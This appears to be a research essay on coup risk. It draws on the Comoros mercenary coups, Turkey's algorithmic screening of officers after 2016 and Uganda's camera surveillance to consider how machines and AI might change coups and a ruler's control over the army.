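Foreign mercenaries are probably the closest historical precedent for an army of machines, because they too can give a small group an armed force that does not depend on the national army. The best-known case is the Comoros, a poor island state between Mozambique and Madagascar that declared independence from France in July 1975. In *Comoros*, Massey and Baker (2009) count 21 coups and coup attempts there since independence. The French mercenary Bob Denard organised four of them, in 1975, 1978, 1989 and 1995.

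Much of the detail comes from *The Abdallah Regime*, in the Library of Congress's Country Studies series, and from *Le « temps local » des mercenaires (1978-1989)*, which the historian Bruyere-Ostells wrote using Denard's private papers.

| Year | Attackers | Who resisted | Who paid | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Denard, some associates and local recruits | The president, with 45 armed men on one island | Comorian opponents, perhaps with French help | Government fell on 3 August, last island in late September |
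| 1978 | 22 or 50 mercenaries | A few guards and police | Two exiled politicians | One night |
| 1989 | A presidential guard of 300 to 700, led by about 30 Europeans | Police | South Africa, until the coup | Seized power three days after the president's death |
| 1995 | About 30 mercenaries, joined by several hundred Comorians | Police and some soldiers | Funds that Denard raised | One night for most targets |

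In the first coup, four weeks after independence, six opposition parties overthrew President Ahmed Abdallah. The National Interest's *Meet Bob Denard*, a popular account, reports that aides of the politician Ali Soilih offered Denard a $15,000 advance. Denard arrived on a commercial flight and sent young Comorians racing across the main island with unloaded weapons as a show of force. According to Country Studies, some observers thought French businesses, or even the French government, had helped with money and equipment.

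Three years later Denard removed Soilih and brought back Abdallah, who had financed the operation with another exile. The mercenaries sailed from France in March 1978 and landed near the capital, Moroni, in mid-May. According to The National Interest's *The Frenchman Who Pioneered the Modern Mercenary Industry*, they killed four guards and police officers on the way to the palace and found Soilih in bed. The party was tiny for the overthrow of a government. Bruyere-Ostells puts it at 22 men and Country Studies' *The Soilih Regime* at 50.

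The fullest account of the 1995 coup is Denard's memoir, *Corsaire de la République* (1998), though he had an obvious interest in looking honourable. He writes that both Abdallah's family and friends of the opposition politician Mohamed Taki begged him to return. About 30 men landed by night, captured President Said Mohamed Djohar at home and by dawn held everything they wanted except the radio building, which they then took by assault.

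### Why so few were enough

In the 1980s the Comorian army had about 1,000 soldiers, and Moroni, the capital, had about 30,000 inhabitants. A group that surprised the president there at night faced few armed opponents nearby, and no large garrisons elsewhere could march on the city. Distance still helped the losing side a little. In 1975 Abdallah escaped to Nzwani, the island where he had most support, and held it for more than seven weeks.

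In 1978 the regular army did not resist. Soilih had dismissed some 3,500 civil servants, food had run short, and a youth militia was attacking village elders and raiding mosques. Country Studies attributes the army's inaction to Soilih's resulting loss of support. Under Singh's coordination theory, the army may also have stayed passive because no unit had reason to expect another to fight for him. A simpler explanation is that experienced former paratroopers frightened a weak army, and the evidence from 1978 can't rule that out. But if the story about the unloaded weapons of 1975 is accurate, they could only have worked by changing what people expected.

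The landing parties also had local help. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Working Group on the use of mercenaries* (2014) says that most of the coups involved Comorians who hoped for money or political power. In 1995 a Comorian captain whom Denard had freed from prison became head of a military committee, and The Independent reported that the government later amnestied 400 to 700 Comorians implicated in the coup. So the mercenaries replaced the troops that plotters would normally have to recruit for the first assault, but they still needed local politicians and enough soldiers willing to join them or stand aside.

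The army was less passive in 1995 than in 1978. *France condemns yet another coup on Comoros Islands* (1995), a newspaper report from the second day of the coup, described government troops surrounding the camp where Denard held the president, and police still resisting. France intervened before the fight was decided, so it is unknown whether the troops and police would have defeated Denard.

### The guard that Abdallah could not dismiss

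After the 1978 coup, the mercenaries built Abdallah a presidential guard, because he needed protection and they needed somewhere to stay. In 1979 the guard had 200 Comorians and 20 foreigners. Ten years later it had about 700 members, including some 30 Europeans. It answered only to the president and stood outside the army's chain of command, which made it a clear case of counterbalancing. The regular soldiers resented it, as De Bruin's findings would suggest.

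Denard and the other officers became rich and powerful. Denard co-owned the country's largest import-export firm with Abdallah and ran a security company that guarded South African hotels. South Africa's apartheid government paid for the guard, at about US$3 million a year. Bruyere-Ostells found that three-quarters of this money came from the defence ministry, chiefly from secret-service funds. In return, South Africa got a listening post on the islands and Comorian passports for agents who were buying weapons in breach of an international embargo. Abdallah therefore relied for protection on a man who depended on a foreign government for pay.

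The foreign officers who commanded Abdallah's guard had no local following, but he still needed Comorians to fill most of its ranks, and their loyalty was uncertain. In March 1985 about thirty Comorian guards with ties to a banned opposition party mutinied against their European officers. The officers quickly put down the mutiny, and three mutineers died.

By 1989 France and South Africa both wanted the mercenaries out. The guard's reputation embarrassed France, and South Africa was trying to make peace with its neighbours as the Cold War ended. A French adviser recommended dissolving the guard, and Abdallah agreed with the two governments to expel Denard and the other European officers by the end of the year. Abdallah died in the palace on the night of 26 November. According to Bruyere-Ostells, the mercenaries had faked an attack to convince him that he still needed them, and one of them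 shot him during the argument that followed. Denard first blamed the army, then called the shooting an accident, and a French court later acquitted him.

On 29 November the guard disarmed the army, killed 27 police officers, removed the interim president and installed Djohar. The takeover is a clear example of the guardianship dilemma. It also resembles the coups that officers launch when they expect a purge, since Abdallah had threatened to dismiss the guard's commanders while they still controlled the country's strongest force.

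### Why France could end it

The guard had beaten every armed force on the islands, but it could not govern for long. South Africa cut off its money. France suspended aid and assembled troops on Mayotte, a neighbouring island that had stayed French, while Comorian civil servants went on strike and the schools closed. Denard surrendered to French forces on 15 December without a fight. The UN working group credits the general strike, whereas Bruyere-Ostells emphasises the change in French and South African interests. Both probably mattered, because the strike made the country hard to run, but French troops were the ones able to make the mercenaries leave.

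In 1995 the French foreign ministry at first only condemned the coup. About six days after Denard's landing, France sent around 600 commandos. In one clash, about 40 of them fought 30 Comorian soldiers and four mercenaries, and reporters saw at least three dead, according to Deseret News' *Mercenary surrenders on Comoros* (1995). Denard surrendered a week after the coup began, according to Cohen's *Comoros coup leader surrenders to France* (1995). That is almost exactly the seven-day threshold for counting a coup as successful.

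French forces took Djohar to Réunion, a French island, instead of putting him back in office, and his prime minister formed a government without him, according to Deseret News' *Leader of coup departs as troops hail amnesty* (1995). A foreign protector can defeat a coup and still let the ruler fall, as France did with Djohar but not with Gabon's M'ba.

### The journey as the weak point

Hired soldiers are hard for the target government to watch because they meet and train abroad. But they have to cross borders with weapons, and other governments may notice. At the 3 per cent risk of exposure per person assumed in the earlier secrecy calculation, a party of 22 would stay secret about half the time and a party of 50 about one time in five.

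A plot against Equatorial Guinea, a small oil-producing state in Central Africa, failed at this stage. Its backers, mainly British financiers, planned to replace President Teodoro Obiang with an exiled politician, Severo Moto. Prosecutors alleged that companies linked to the plotters would have received preferential oil rights in return. On 7 March 2004 Zimbabwe arrested the mercenaries, led by the former British officer Simon Mann, before they reached the country, so Obiang's army never had to choose a side. Many people credit Nigel Morgan, a security consultant with close ties to South African intelligence, with exposing the plot.

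In 1983 an exiled Comorian politician recruited mercenaries to overthrow Abdallah, but six of them were arrested in Australia, where they testified against their recruiter.

Denard may have succeeded in 1978 partly because the people who found out let him go ahead. Bruyere-Ostells writes that the French authorities knew of the operation, and two former senior French intelligence officials have supported Denard's claim that their service covered for him. The UN working group could not establish how far foreign governments were responsible. If the officials are right, the secrecy calculation overstates the danger in this case, because a friendly intelligence service knew of the plot and did not stop it.

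These cases show that a group can avoid recruiting from the national army and still need the silence or consent of many people elsewhere, including financiers, arms dealers and foreign officials. There are too few cases to show how often such plots fail in transit.

### From hired soldiers to machines

The Comorian cases involved human soldiers, so any lessons for machines must be inferred. Three features seem likely to carry over. A few people could start a coup without first winning over a unit of the national army. The force's loyalty would come from outside the country's society, so ties of family, religion or region would do little to restrain it. Whoever used the force would depend on a sponsor.

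That sponsor might have more power over machines than South Africa had over the guard. When South Africa stopped paying the guards in 1989, they kept their rifles and held the capital for another week and a half. Supplier control is the power of a vendor or foreign patron to disable, withhold or redirect a system it provides. A supplier that can switch off a drone's software could do so within minutes, while one that withholds spare parts could ground a fleet more slowly. Rulers who rely on foreign soldiers, such as those of Russia's Africa Corps, already face the slower form of this control.

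The guard's officers had salaries and businesses to protect, and they took power when Abdallah tried to get rid of them. Drones have no such interests, so they would not resist if a ruler scrapped them. Machines could also replace the Comorian rank and file who mutinied in 1985. But the engineers and operators who keep a drone fleet working would have jobs to protect, and they could bargain or plot as Denard did. If only thirty people knew how to run the fleet, the ruler would have roughly as many people to fear as Abdallah did. Scenarios of fully automated armies assume that even these people are no longer needed.

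Machines also need maintenance, electricity or fuel, and often working communications. Thirty mercenaries could live for weeks on a ship and fight with the weapons they carried. A fleet of armed drones would need a secure base soon after it arrived, and its users would have to rely on local workers or bring their own. Weapons could not have ended the strike of 1989 either, because they cannot staff a school or a ministry.

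### How far a small island is a guide

Professor O'Kane, a coup scholar quoted in Times Higher Education's *Eye witness*, thought the Comoros might be "fascinating for its exceptionality" and not typical of coups elsewhere. The small scale of the fighting supports this view. When African Union and Comorian troops retook Nzwani from a rebellious island president in 2008, about 450 soldiers landed against at most 400 militiamen and met little resistance. Grey Dynamics recounts Denard's failed 1977 coup attempt in Benin, a larger mainland state, which also suggests that the Comoros was unusual. The country was unusually prone to coups even without Denard, who organised only four of the 21, so his successes partly reflect how easily any Comorian government could fall.

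A rough calculation shows why this method is hard to use against a larger army. Fifty mercenaries against an army of 1,000 is one attacker for every 20 soldiers. Against an army of 20,000, the same ratio would take 1,000 mercenaries, and it would be very hard to recruit and move that many in secret. Machines might change this, because one operator could control many weapons, so the number of plotters could stay small as the force grew. A larger force would still need more shipments, power and repairs.

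The ratio matters less if the army stands aside, as it did in 1978. A large army may also stand aside if its officers no longer support the ruler. But a larger country usually has garrisons far from the capital, whose commanders have time to learn how strong the attackers are and what other units are doing. Even a force of machines that took the palace in one night would have to convince those commanders that it could hold the rest of the country.

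## Turkey, 2016: phones, plotters and the scoring of officers by algorithm

Turkey is not a fragile state. It has a strong central government and detailed records on its citizens, but it is a useful comparison because its data-driven screening of officers is unusually well documented. After soldiers tried to overthrow the government on 15 July 2016, the navy used a spreadsheet to score officers for disloyalty. The admiral who designed it and some of the officers who lost their jobs have described how it worked. People chose the criteria and set the points, so the spreadsheet was not AI, and any lessons for AI screening are inferences.

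### The night of 15 July

More than 8,000 military personnel took part in the coup attempt, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). They bombed the parliament building, blocked the Bosphorus bridges with tanks and took the chief of the general staff hostage. More than 250 people died, and by morning the attempt had largely collapsed. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Turkish cleric who lived in the United States until his death in 2024. The government calls them the Fethullahist Terrorist Organisation, or FETÖ. The movement denies any involvement.

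*Algorithmic persecution in Turkey’s post-coup crackdown* (Turkut and Yıldız, 2021) cites an official count of 8,651 participants in the coup attempt, about 1.5 per cent of the armed forces. Nearly all the military was therefore loyal or uncommitted when the attempt began.

Plotters in Istanbul coordinated through a WhatsApp group. At about 9.15 p.m. a Major Çelebioğlu told its members that he would post announcements there and pass their news on to Ankara, according to Bellingcat's *Transcript of Turkey Coup Plotters WhatsApp Group* (2016). Daily Sabah's *Coup plotters' messages shed light on a dark night* (2016) reported that the major had set up the group for 144 officers. In a longer analysis, Bellingcat counted two brigadiers and eleven colonels among the members and concluded that other groups probably covered the rest of the country. The app let one major reach officers in many units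 at once, but it also left a written record, which journalists had translated within ten days.

The plotters started at about 9.30 p.m., five and a half hours earlier than planned, because word of the plot had leaked. Small units under junior officers closed the bridges on a busy Friday evening, when many people were out to see them. The captive chief of staff, Hulusi Akar, refused to sign the plotters' order or announce the takeover on television, so the order went out over a brigadier general's name. Singh's finding that coups with senior leaders succeed more often suggests why Akar's refusal hurt the plotters. Without his name on the order, other commanders had less reason to think the whole army was behind it.

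Soldiers also seized the state broadcaster, TRT, according to a timeline from the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Around midnight one plotter warned the WhatsApp group that "Privately owned TV stations must be silenced", according to the technology site Techdirt. Shortly afterwards President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on private channels by video call and urged supporters to take to the streets. The call showed viewers that he was free and that the plotters did not control the news. It depended on viewers believing it was genuine, and convincing fabricated video could make such calls harder to trust. But so much else went wrong for the plotters that nobody can say how much the call changed the outcome.

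### The FETÖ-Meter

Rear Admiral Cihat Yaycı, who ran the navy's personnel department, designed the spreadsheet that became known as the FETÖ-Meter. Turkut and Yıldız interviewed ten dismissed naval officers, all now refugees or asylum seekers in Europe, who have an obvious reason to discredit the tool. But much of the detail comes from a score card that a pro-government journalist published in 2018 and that Yaycı confirmed was authentic.

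A special unit began using the tool in September 2016. It collected data from sixteen ministries and twenty-five other public bodies, including nineteen million lines of bank records. It also processed call and internet records for about a million phone numbers. By September 2018 the unit had examined 810,000 people, including serving and retired officers and their relatives, according to Daily Sabah's *Turkish Army taps into technology, intelligence to weed out FETÖ* (2018). The newspaper, which supports the government, said the tool had identified 4,500 suspects in the navy.

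The published card had 58 main criteria, and Yaycı later gave the number as 97. The table shows a few of them.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Used or downloaded the messaging app ByLock | 4.0 |
| Donated to an organisation that the government closed after the coup attempt | 3.0 |
| Behaved suspiciously during the coup attempt, or took part in it | 1.8 to 3.0 |
| Has a relative dismissed by emergency decree | 0.05 to 2.5 |
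| Has uneven grades in foreign-language exams | 0.8 to 1.5 |
| Received high evaluations from superiors | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Served at NATO or in another post abroad | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Divorced in 2015 or 2016 | 0.15 |

Officers received more points for downloading a chat app than for taking part in the coup attempt. Those who scored below 1 were to be monitored, and those who scored between 1 and 2 faced a thorough investigation. A score from 2 to 3 meant suspension or dismissal, and anything higher meant dismissal.

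Officials counted professional success against officers because they believed that Gülen's followers had cheated in exams, promoted one another and jailed their rivals on false charges. But the criteria also describe a good officer. If the points simply add up, an officer with no known link to Gülen could score 2.2, enough for suspension or dismissal, by graduating with high marks (0.2), impressing superiors (0.6), training for the general staff (0.7), working as an aide to a senior commander (0.4) and serving abroad (0.3). One interviewee told Turkut and Yıldız that the navy had justified a dismissal by citing a master's degree from Purdue University, a mark of 97.5 in an English exam and service as a military attaché. An exiled journalist applied the criteria to Yaycı and got 5.8 points, as Cevheri Güven reports for the exile news site Turkish Minute.

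Sources disagree about how many people lost their jobs because of the tool. Turkut and Yıldız attribute all 20,311 military dismissals up to October 2020 to it, while Statewatch's *Algorithmic persecution based on massive privacy violations*, the press release for their study, puts the number above 13,000. Both figures look too high. The dismissals began in July 2016, two months before the unit started work, and the army was not due to adopt the algorithm until March 2019, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkey navy's incredible algorithm in fight against Gulen* (2019). Güven's figure, which covers only the navy, is easier to believe. The navy had expelled 3,934 people by December 2020, 2,620 of them in connection with the software.

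Yaycı called the tool a "decision support program", but its results depended heavily on who ran it. The government relied on one faction of officers to decide whether their rivals were loyal. Yaycı staffed the unit with personal associates and with officers who had been prosecuted in earlier trials that the government now blames on Gülen's followers. A former member said the unit worked from lists of suspects that these officers had compiled before the coup attempt. Yaycı said he had begun designing such a system seven or eight years earlier.

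### ByLock and the people wrongly listed

Using ByLock carried so many points because Turkish intelligence had concluded that only members of Gülen's network used it. The app offered encrypted messages and calls, and anyone could download it from the main app stores from early 2014 until early 2016. In early 2016 the intelligence service got into the app's server, found 215,092 registrations and recovered about 17 million messages.

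ByLock users did not have to give their names, so investigators took the server's internet addresses and searched phone companies' traffic records for devices that had connected to them. They then looked up who held each account. A connection alone didn't prove that the phone's owner had used ByLock. In December 2017 the authorities removed 11,480 people from the list because another program, known as Purple Brain, had sent their phones to the server without their knowledge. That was equal to about 9 per cent of the 129,862 people on the list earlier that year, and it counts only errors of this kind. Boston Review describes Mustafa Yaman, whom officials listed as a ByLock user because of an app that calculated prayer times.

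Naval officers told Turkut and Yıldız about other errors. One said the records showed 96 hours of continuous use, which an expert witness called impossible. Another lost his job while the navy was still waiting for the intelligence service to check him and about 2,000 other officers. The service later replied that it had found no trace of the app on his phone.

Many civilians went to prison on the same evidence. Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher, was sentenced to six years and three months, mainly for using ByLock. In September 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found, by 11 votes to 6, that Turkey had punished him without a proper basis in law and, by 16 votes to 1, that his trial had been unfair. Turkish courts had equated using the app with knowingly joining a terrorist organisation, whatever the messages contained. The European Court wrote in *Türkiye must address systemic problem of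 convictions for terrorism offences* (2023) that this created "an almost automatic presumption of guilt". The Turkish courts had also failed to explain why he could not see the raw data on him. The ruling allows electronic evidence, as long as the accused can challenge it and the prosecution still proves intent.

Turkish courts have mostly not changed course. The court that retried Yalçınkaya in 2024 convicted him again and repeated its earlier findings, according to the Arrested Lawyers Initiative (2025), an advocacy group. The European court has meanwhile applied its ruling to other applicants in batches:

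- 239 in July 2025, as reported in Courthouse News' *Using an encrypted messaging app isn't enough evidence of terrorism* (2025)
- 2,420 in December 2025, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom, a rights group run by Turkish exiles
- 893 in June 2026, according to the group's *ECtHR faults Turkey in 893 more cases over systemic flaws*
- 947 in September 2026, as reported in Haberler's *Yeneroğlu, AİHM'in ByLock kararlarında 947 başvurucuya ihlal tespitini değerlendirdi* (2026)

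That makes about 4,500 people, while Turkey has convicted more than 126,000 over alleged links to the movement since 2016. In July 2026, between the last two batches, Turkey's Constitutional Court rejected another ByLock user's claim, according to Samanyolu Haber's *AYM, AİHM kararını yok saydı* (2026).

### Why most of the officers flagged would be innocent

Even a far more accurate test would mostly flag innocent officers, because plotters are so rare. In an invented example, an army has 10,000 officers, 20 of whom are plotting, and a test catches 95 per cent of plotters but wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else. The test finds 19 plotters but also flags about 200 innocent officers, so only about 9 per cent of those flagged are guilty.

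The ruler can change this result by moving the threshold, the score at which the test flags an officer. A higher threshold spares more innocent officers but misses more plotters. The table uses plausible but invented rates.

| Threshold | Plotters caught | Innocent officers flagged | Share of those flagged who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 99%, wrongly flags 10%) | 20 | 998 | 2% |
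| Middle (95%, 2%) | 19 | 200 | 9% |
| High (70%, 0.2%) | 14 | 20 | 41% |
| Very high (40%, 0.02%) | 8 | 2 | 80% |

No row is clearly best. At the low threshold, the ruler would have to investigate or dismiss a tenth of the officer corps. At the very high threshold, 12 plotters remain free and may have learned from the arrests that they are in danger. But eight arrests might be enough if one prisoner names the rest.

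A second test would help greatly if its errors were independent of the first test's errors. With the same 95 and 2 per cent rates, both tests would flag 18 plotters and only about 4 innocent officers. But the FETÖ-Meter's criteria were not independent. An officer whose sister worked at a Gülen school was more likely to have relatives with accounts at Bank Asya, a bank linked to the movement. Adding up such criteria can count one family connection several times.

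The result also depends on what the test measures. If 200 of the 10,000 officers belonged to a suspect movement, about half the officers flagged by a test with the same error rates would be members. But most members might know nothing of any plot. The FETÖ-Meter tested for membership, so even a perfect version would not have shown which officers would join a coup.

Some rulers may not mind false positives. An article in Small Wars Journal (2025) points out that leaders who are already becoming more autocratic often use a failed coup to justify purges that strengthen them. Such a ruler may be happy to remove an innocent officer who belongs to a rival group.

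### Whether screening deters plots or provokes them

Evidence from before July 2016 weakens the case that surveillance deters plotters. Turkish intelligence used ByLock to identify nearly 40,000 alleged members of Gülen's network, including 600 ranking military personnel, an official said in Reuters' *Amateur messaging app helped to map Turkish coup*. The network found out and stopped using the app, but the coup attempt went ahead anyway. The same official said that nobody had used ByLock to plan it. A military official claimed that many of the people identified through ByLock took part, according to IBTimes UK's *Identities of Turkey coup plotters exposed by 'amateur' messaging app*. If so, the data gave some indication of who might join a plot, but did not reveal the plot in time to prevent it.

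The surveillance may have hastened the attempt. An engineer in police intelligence leaked the list, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish intelligence unveils secret codes used before coup attempt*. Gülen's network came to believe that the 600 would lose their posts at the Supreme Military Council's meeting at the end of July, and analysts suggested that the plotters may have brought their plan forward in response. Much of this account comes from unnamed sources and fits the government's version of events, but it is consistent with research on purges, in which officers who expect dismissal sometimes act first.

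The earlier calculation of when an officer joins a coup can include this fear. As before, *p* is the chance of success, *b* the gain from winning and *c* the cost of joining a coup that fails. Let *f* be what the officer expects to lose if the government survives, even after staying out. The officer then gains by joining if

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* > −(1 − *p*)*f*, which rearranges to *p* > (*c* − *f*)/(*b* + *c* − *f*), provided that *f* is smaller than *c*.

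With the earlier gain of 1 and loss of 3, an officer who expects to lose 2 anyway needs a 1/2 chance of success to justify joining the plot, rather than 3/4. This applies to innocent and guilty officers alike. In the example of 10,000 officers, the middle threshold wrongly flags 200. If a tenth of them responded by joining the plot, it would gain 20 members, as many as it began with.

Turkey offers little direct evidence that false accusations have this effect. If the government was right about the 600 officers, they feared accurate accusations. The navy's later screening did cause anger. An officer who attended one of Yaycı's briefings said it lasted more than six hours and that a commander stood up to say the criteria made no sense. But the screening came after the coup attempt had failed, when officers had little reason to think another would succeed, and dismissed officers no longer commanded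 troops.

Turkey has had no coup attempt since 2016. That is weak evidence that the screening worked, because the army had not seized power since 1980 and the government carried out a huge purge at the same time. Even an inaccurate purge can prevent coups if it removes enough officers.

### What language models change

The biggest change AI brings is a reduction in labour. At ten seconds each, reading the 17 million ByLock messages would take a person about 47,000 hours, or a year's work for some 24 people. Current language models could read them in days, and could also link them to bank records, postings and family ties. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) note in *From Democracies to Autocracies* that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of surveillance. They compare six AI surveillance and policing systems, none of which is used to screen a country's own officers.

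With a smaller staff, fewer people could also leak the results, as the engineer did in 2016. But the ruler would depend more on those who remained. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as disloyalty, and a technician who controls the software could remove a friend from the list or add a rival.

Better software cannot easily make up for the lack of past plots to learn from. Most armies have seen only a few, and developers cannot be sure which officers were involved. A model trained on Turkey's dismissals would learn whom the government dismissed, which is a poor guide to who had plotted. Its accuracy would also be hard to measure. If a model caught 19 of 20 known plotters in a test, its true detection rate could still plausibly be as low as 75 per cent.

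Officers also adapt to surveillance. Middle East Eye's *Turkey releases hacked message implicating Gulen followers in coup* cites officials who said that some ByLock users switched to another app, Eagle, after ByLock became unsafe. The Istanbul plotters used WhatsApp. As surveillance improves, the most careful plotters will leave less data than innocent officers do.

Much of the remaining information comes from informers, who have motives of their own. At one briefing Yaycı urged officers to confess and tell what they knew in return for "a safe way out". Some of those he had identified did help uncover others, according to Daily Sabah. But a frightened officer can also escape punishment by naming somebody innocent, and several of the officers Turkut and Yıldız interviewed described torture, in some cases to extract names. A language model might detect contradictions between such statements,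 but it could not reliably determine which one was true.

Turkey's justice ministry already has an AI tool that analyses case files and predicts which terrorist organisation a suspect may be linked to. By June 2026 it was available to every judge and prosecutor, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish government using AI tool to predict alleged ‘terrorist group’ links*. An official had earlier described it as a way to correct data-entry errors. The ministry has not published the tool's false-positive rate. Ali Yıldız, who co-wrote the FETÖ-Meter study, warned that a model trained on past prosecutions could repeat the reasoning that the European court has rejected. The tool does not screen soldiers, but a similar system for the armed forces would face the same problem if it were trained on records of the purges.

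A fragile state would find it harder to copy the Turkish method, because many of its people have no bank account and its ministries keep poor records. But a small army would make errors easier to check. A test that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of 500 officers would produce only ten false suspects, few enough for the ruler's staff to investigate one by one. If the government hired a foreign company to run the software, that company could learn which officers the ruler distrusted.

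## Uganda: camera networks, protest and coup risk

Turkey screened its officers for disloyalty. Several weaker states have instead spent heavily on monitoring their citizens, for example through cameras, phones and social media. In CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent*, the digital-rights researcher Wairagala Wakabi says at least 11 African governments have put more than $2 billion into Chinese-built systems that monitor public spaces. One of them is Uganda, where President Yoweri Museveni has ruled since 1986.

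Street cameras reveal little about plots among officers, but they could still make a coup less likely by helping a ruler prevent large protests. Such protests raise the risk of a coup because they show officers and politicians that the ruler is weak. Researchers have studied the two steps of this argument separately, and the evidence for each step comes from different countries and periods than the evidence for the other.

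### The cameras and the phone hacking

Police began installing the cameras in Kampala, the capital, in July 2018. The deaths of a member of parliament and a senior police officer had made the project more urgent, according to Unwanted Witness' *Surveillance State Parliament Endorses Unregulated Surveillance*. The Chinese company Huawei supplied the system, which cost $126 million and includes face-recognition software. By 2019 about 2,500 of a planned 3,200 cameras were in place in Kampala, Techpoint Africa reported, and the police were extending the network to the rest of the country.

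The police said the cameras would reduce violent crime. Opposition leaders said the police were too corrupt and overburdened to use the footage against criminals and would use it against demonstrators instead, according to Reuters' *Uganda spends US$126 million on surveillance system with facial recognition from Huawei*. A police spokesman denied that the force was using Huawei's technology to monitor opposition figures, according to Fierce Sensors' *Uganda confirms its use of Huawei facial recognition technology*.

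That denial followed a 2019 Wall Street Journal report in which senior security officials said Huawei technicians had personally helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on opponents. In Uganda the target was Robert Kyagulanyi, a singer and opposition politician better known as Bobi Wine. According to Commsrisk's *Huawei Engineers Caught Spying for Governments*, the technicians used Israeli-made spyware to get into one of his WhatsApp groups. Huawei replied that it had "never been engaged in 'hacking' activities", and SecurityWeek reported that both governments also denied the story. The Journal found no evidence of spying on China's behalf, as The China Project's *Huawei helps African governments spy on opponents* (2019) notes.

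The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. If the officials' account is accurate, what happened was quite different from surveillance through the camera network. A few specialists can break into a known opponent's phone, whereas face recognition can identify people in a crowd.

### The election of January 2026

The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice (2021) says the authorities used the cameras to crack down on dissent after the protests of November 2020. The protests began when police arrested two opposition presidential candidates, and more than 100 people died in the unrest, according to *Political policing in Uganda and what it means for the 2026 vote* (The Conversation, 2026).

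The cameras' role in the election of 15 January 2026 is much less clear. The best-documented methods of repression were older ones. The government shut down the internet two days before the vote, and security officers reportedly beat and arrested hundreds of people at opposition rallies. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that soldiers took away two of the opposition party's deputy presidents, whose families then could not find them. The army's commander boasted online that his forces had killed 30 opposition "terrorists", according to Reuters (2026). Amnesty International's *Uganda* (2026) reported that security forces probably killed at least 16 people unlawfully between 15 and 18 January.

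Wakabi says that Uganda uses face recognition to identify and monitor protesters, activists and opposition leaders, even after a protest has ended. It is unknown how many arrests have depended on it. On 16 January soldiers raided Bobi Wine's home and switched off the electricity and his own security cameras, but he escaped and was still in hiding twelve days later. Because he has one of the best-known faces in Uganda, his escape suggests that the system has limits. It is weak evidence of how well the system works on a crowd, though, since street cameras can't see a fugitive who stays indoors.

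The government has kept investing in surveillance. In June 2026, security agencies arrested more than 2,300 people in and around Kampala during two weeks of a campaign against crime, at a time when they were relying more on cameras (allAfrica, *More Than 2,300 Arrested As Kampala Crime Fears Trigger Major Security Crackdown*, 2026). That October, two ministers praised the camera network to parliament (Kimathi, *Ministers Katumba, Otafiire applaud Police CCTVs in crime fight*, 2026).

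### The president's older safeguard

Museveni had already been in power for 32 years when the first of these cameras went up, so they can't explain most of his time in power. His main protection against a coup is the Special Forces Command, an elite force that guards him and that his son, Muhoozi Kainerugaba, led for about a decade. The force is formally part of the army, so it isn't separate enough to meet De Bruin's definition of counterbalancing, but it works much like a presidential guard.

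Museveni's son, Kainerugaba, now commands the whole army. This puts a family member above any officer who might plot, but it also weakens the counterweight to the army, because the same man heads both the army and the force that would have to stop it. Street cameras cannot reduce Museveni's dependence on his son's loyalty. Kainerugaba also has considerable political influence. In 2026 the authorities charged an opposition politician, apparently for criticising him, according to Human Rights Watch's *Uganda* (2026).

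No coup followed the unrest of 2020, although such a crisis might have encouraged one. The guard, the family ties and the cameras were all in place by then, and a single case can't show which of them mattered. The guard is the most likely explanation, since it could have fought a coup directly.

### Why protests lead to coups

An officer who wants the president gone rarely knows how many colleagues agree. When a huge crowd gathers in the capital, every officer learns of it at once and knows the others have too. In the coordination game Singh described, an event like this can change what everybody expects. In Madagascar in October 2025, for example, an army unit sided with young people who had been protesting for weeks, and its colonel took power.

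Brett Casper and Scott Tyson (2014) turned this idea into a formal model in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'état*. In the model, each citizen knows a little about how strong the ruler is, and turnout at a protest combines this knowledge. Elites then use turnout to decide whether to attempt a coup. They react more strongly than the information alone would justify, because they know their colleagues are watching the same crowd. The model also implies that media freedom affects how well a protest works as a signal. Casper and Tyson tested the model on data from many countries and found support for the link between protests and coups.

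In *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty* (2018), Jaclyn Johnson and Clayton Thyne compared protests and coup attempts around the world between 1951 and 2005. They found that coups were more likely when protests were close to the capital and when they were nonviolent. Soldiers may be especially reluctant to shoot at peaceful crowds, and officers stationed near the palace can see such crowds for themselves.

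An internet shutdown like Uganda's makes protests harder to organise, and it may also keep officers in distant garrisons from learning how large the protests are. But the soldiers the government sends to confront the crowd will know and can tell others.

Both studies use data from before face recognition was common. The link between protests and coups may also come from a shared cause. A collapsing economy, for example, can bring people onto the streets and leave the government unable to pay its officers. In that case, clearing the streets removes the signal but leaves the officers' grievance in place. Violence may not help either, since repression was associated with more coups in the tests by Gassebner and colleagues.

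Invented numbers can illustrate how much a ruler could lower the risk of a coup attempt by preventing protests. Suppose a country has a 30 per cent chance of a large protest in any year. The risk of a coup attempt is 6 per cent in a year with such a protest and 2 per cent in a year without one. The overall annual risk is then 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 2, or 3.2 per cent. The table shows how this risk changes if cameras halve the number of protests, with and without two possible side effects.

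| Situation | Chance of a large protest | Coup risk in a protest year | Coup risk in a quiet year | Overall coup risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cameras | 30% | 6% | 2% | 3.2% |
| Cameras halve protests | 15% | 6% | 2% | 2.6% |
| The remaining protests alarm elites more | 15% | 10% | 2% | 3.2% |
| Security chiefs grow more powerful | 15% | 6% | 2.7% | 3.2% |

Halving protests reduces the risk of a coup by only about a fifth, because most of the remaining risk comes from quiet years. The cameras might also have two side effects, either of which would be enough to cancel this gain. A protest that breaks out despite the cameras might alarm elites more, since it shows that people are angry enough to accept the danger. Security chiefs might also gain power if the ruler relied on them to report what the public thinks.

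### Face recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that the technology reduces protest comes from China. Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched records of local unrest to police purchases of face-recognition AI. They used 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog.

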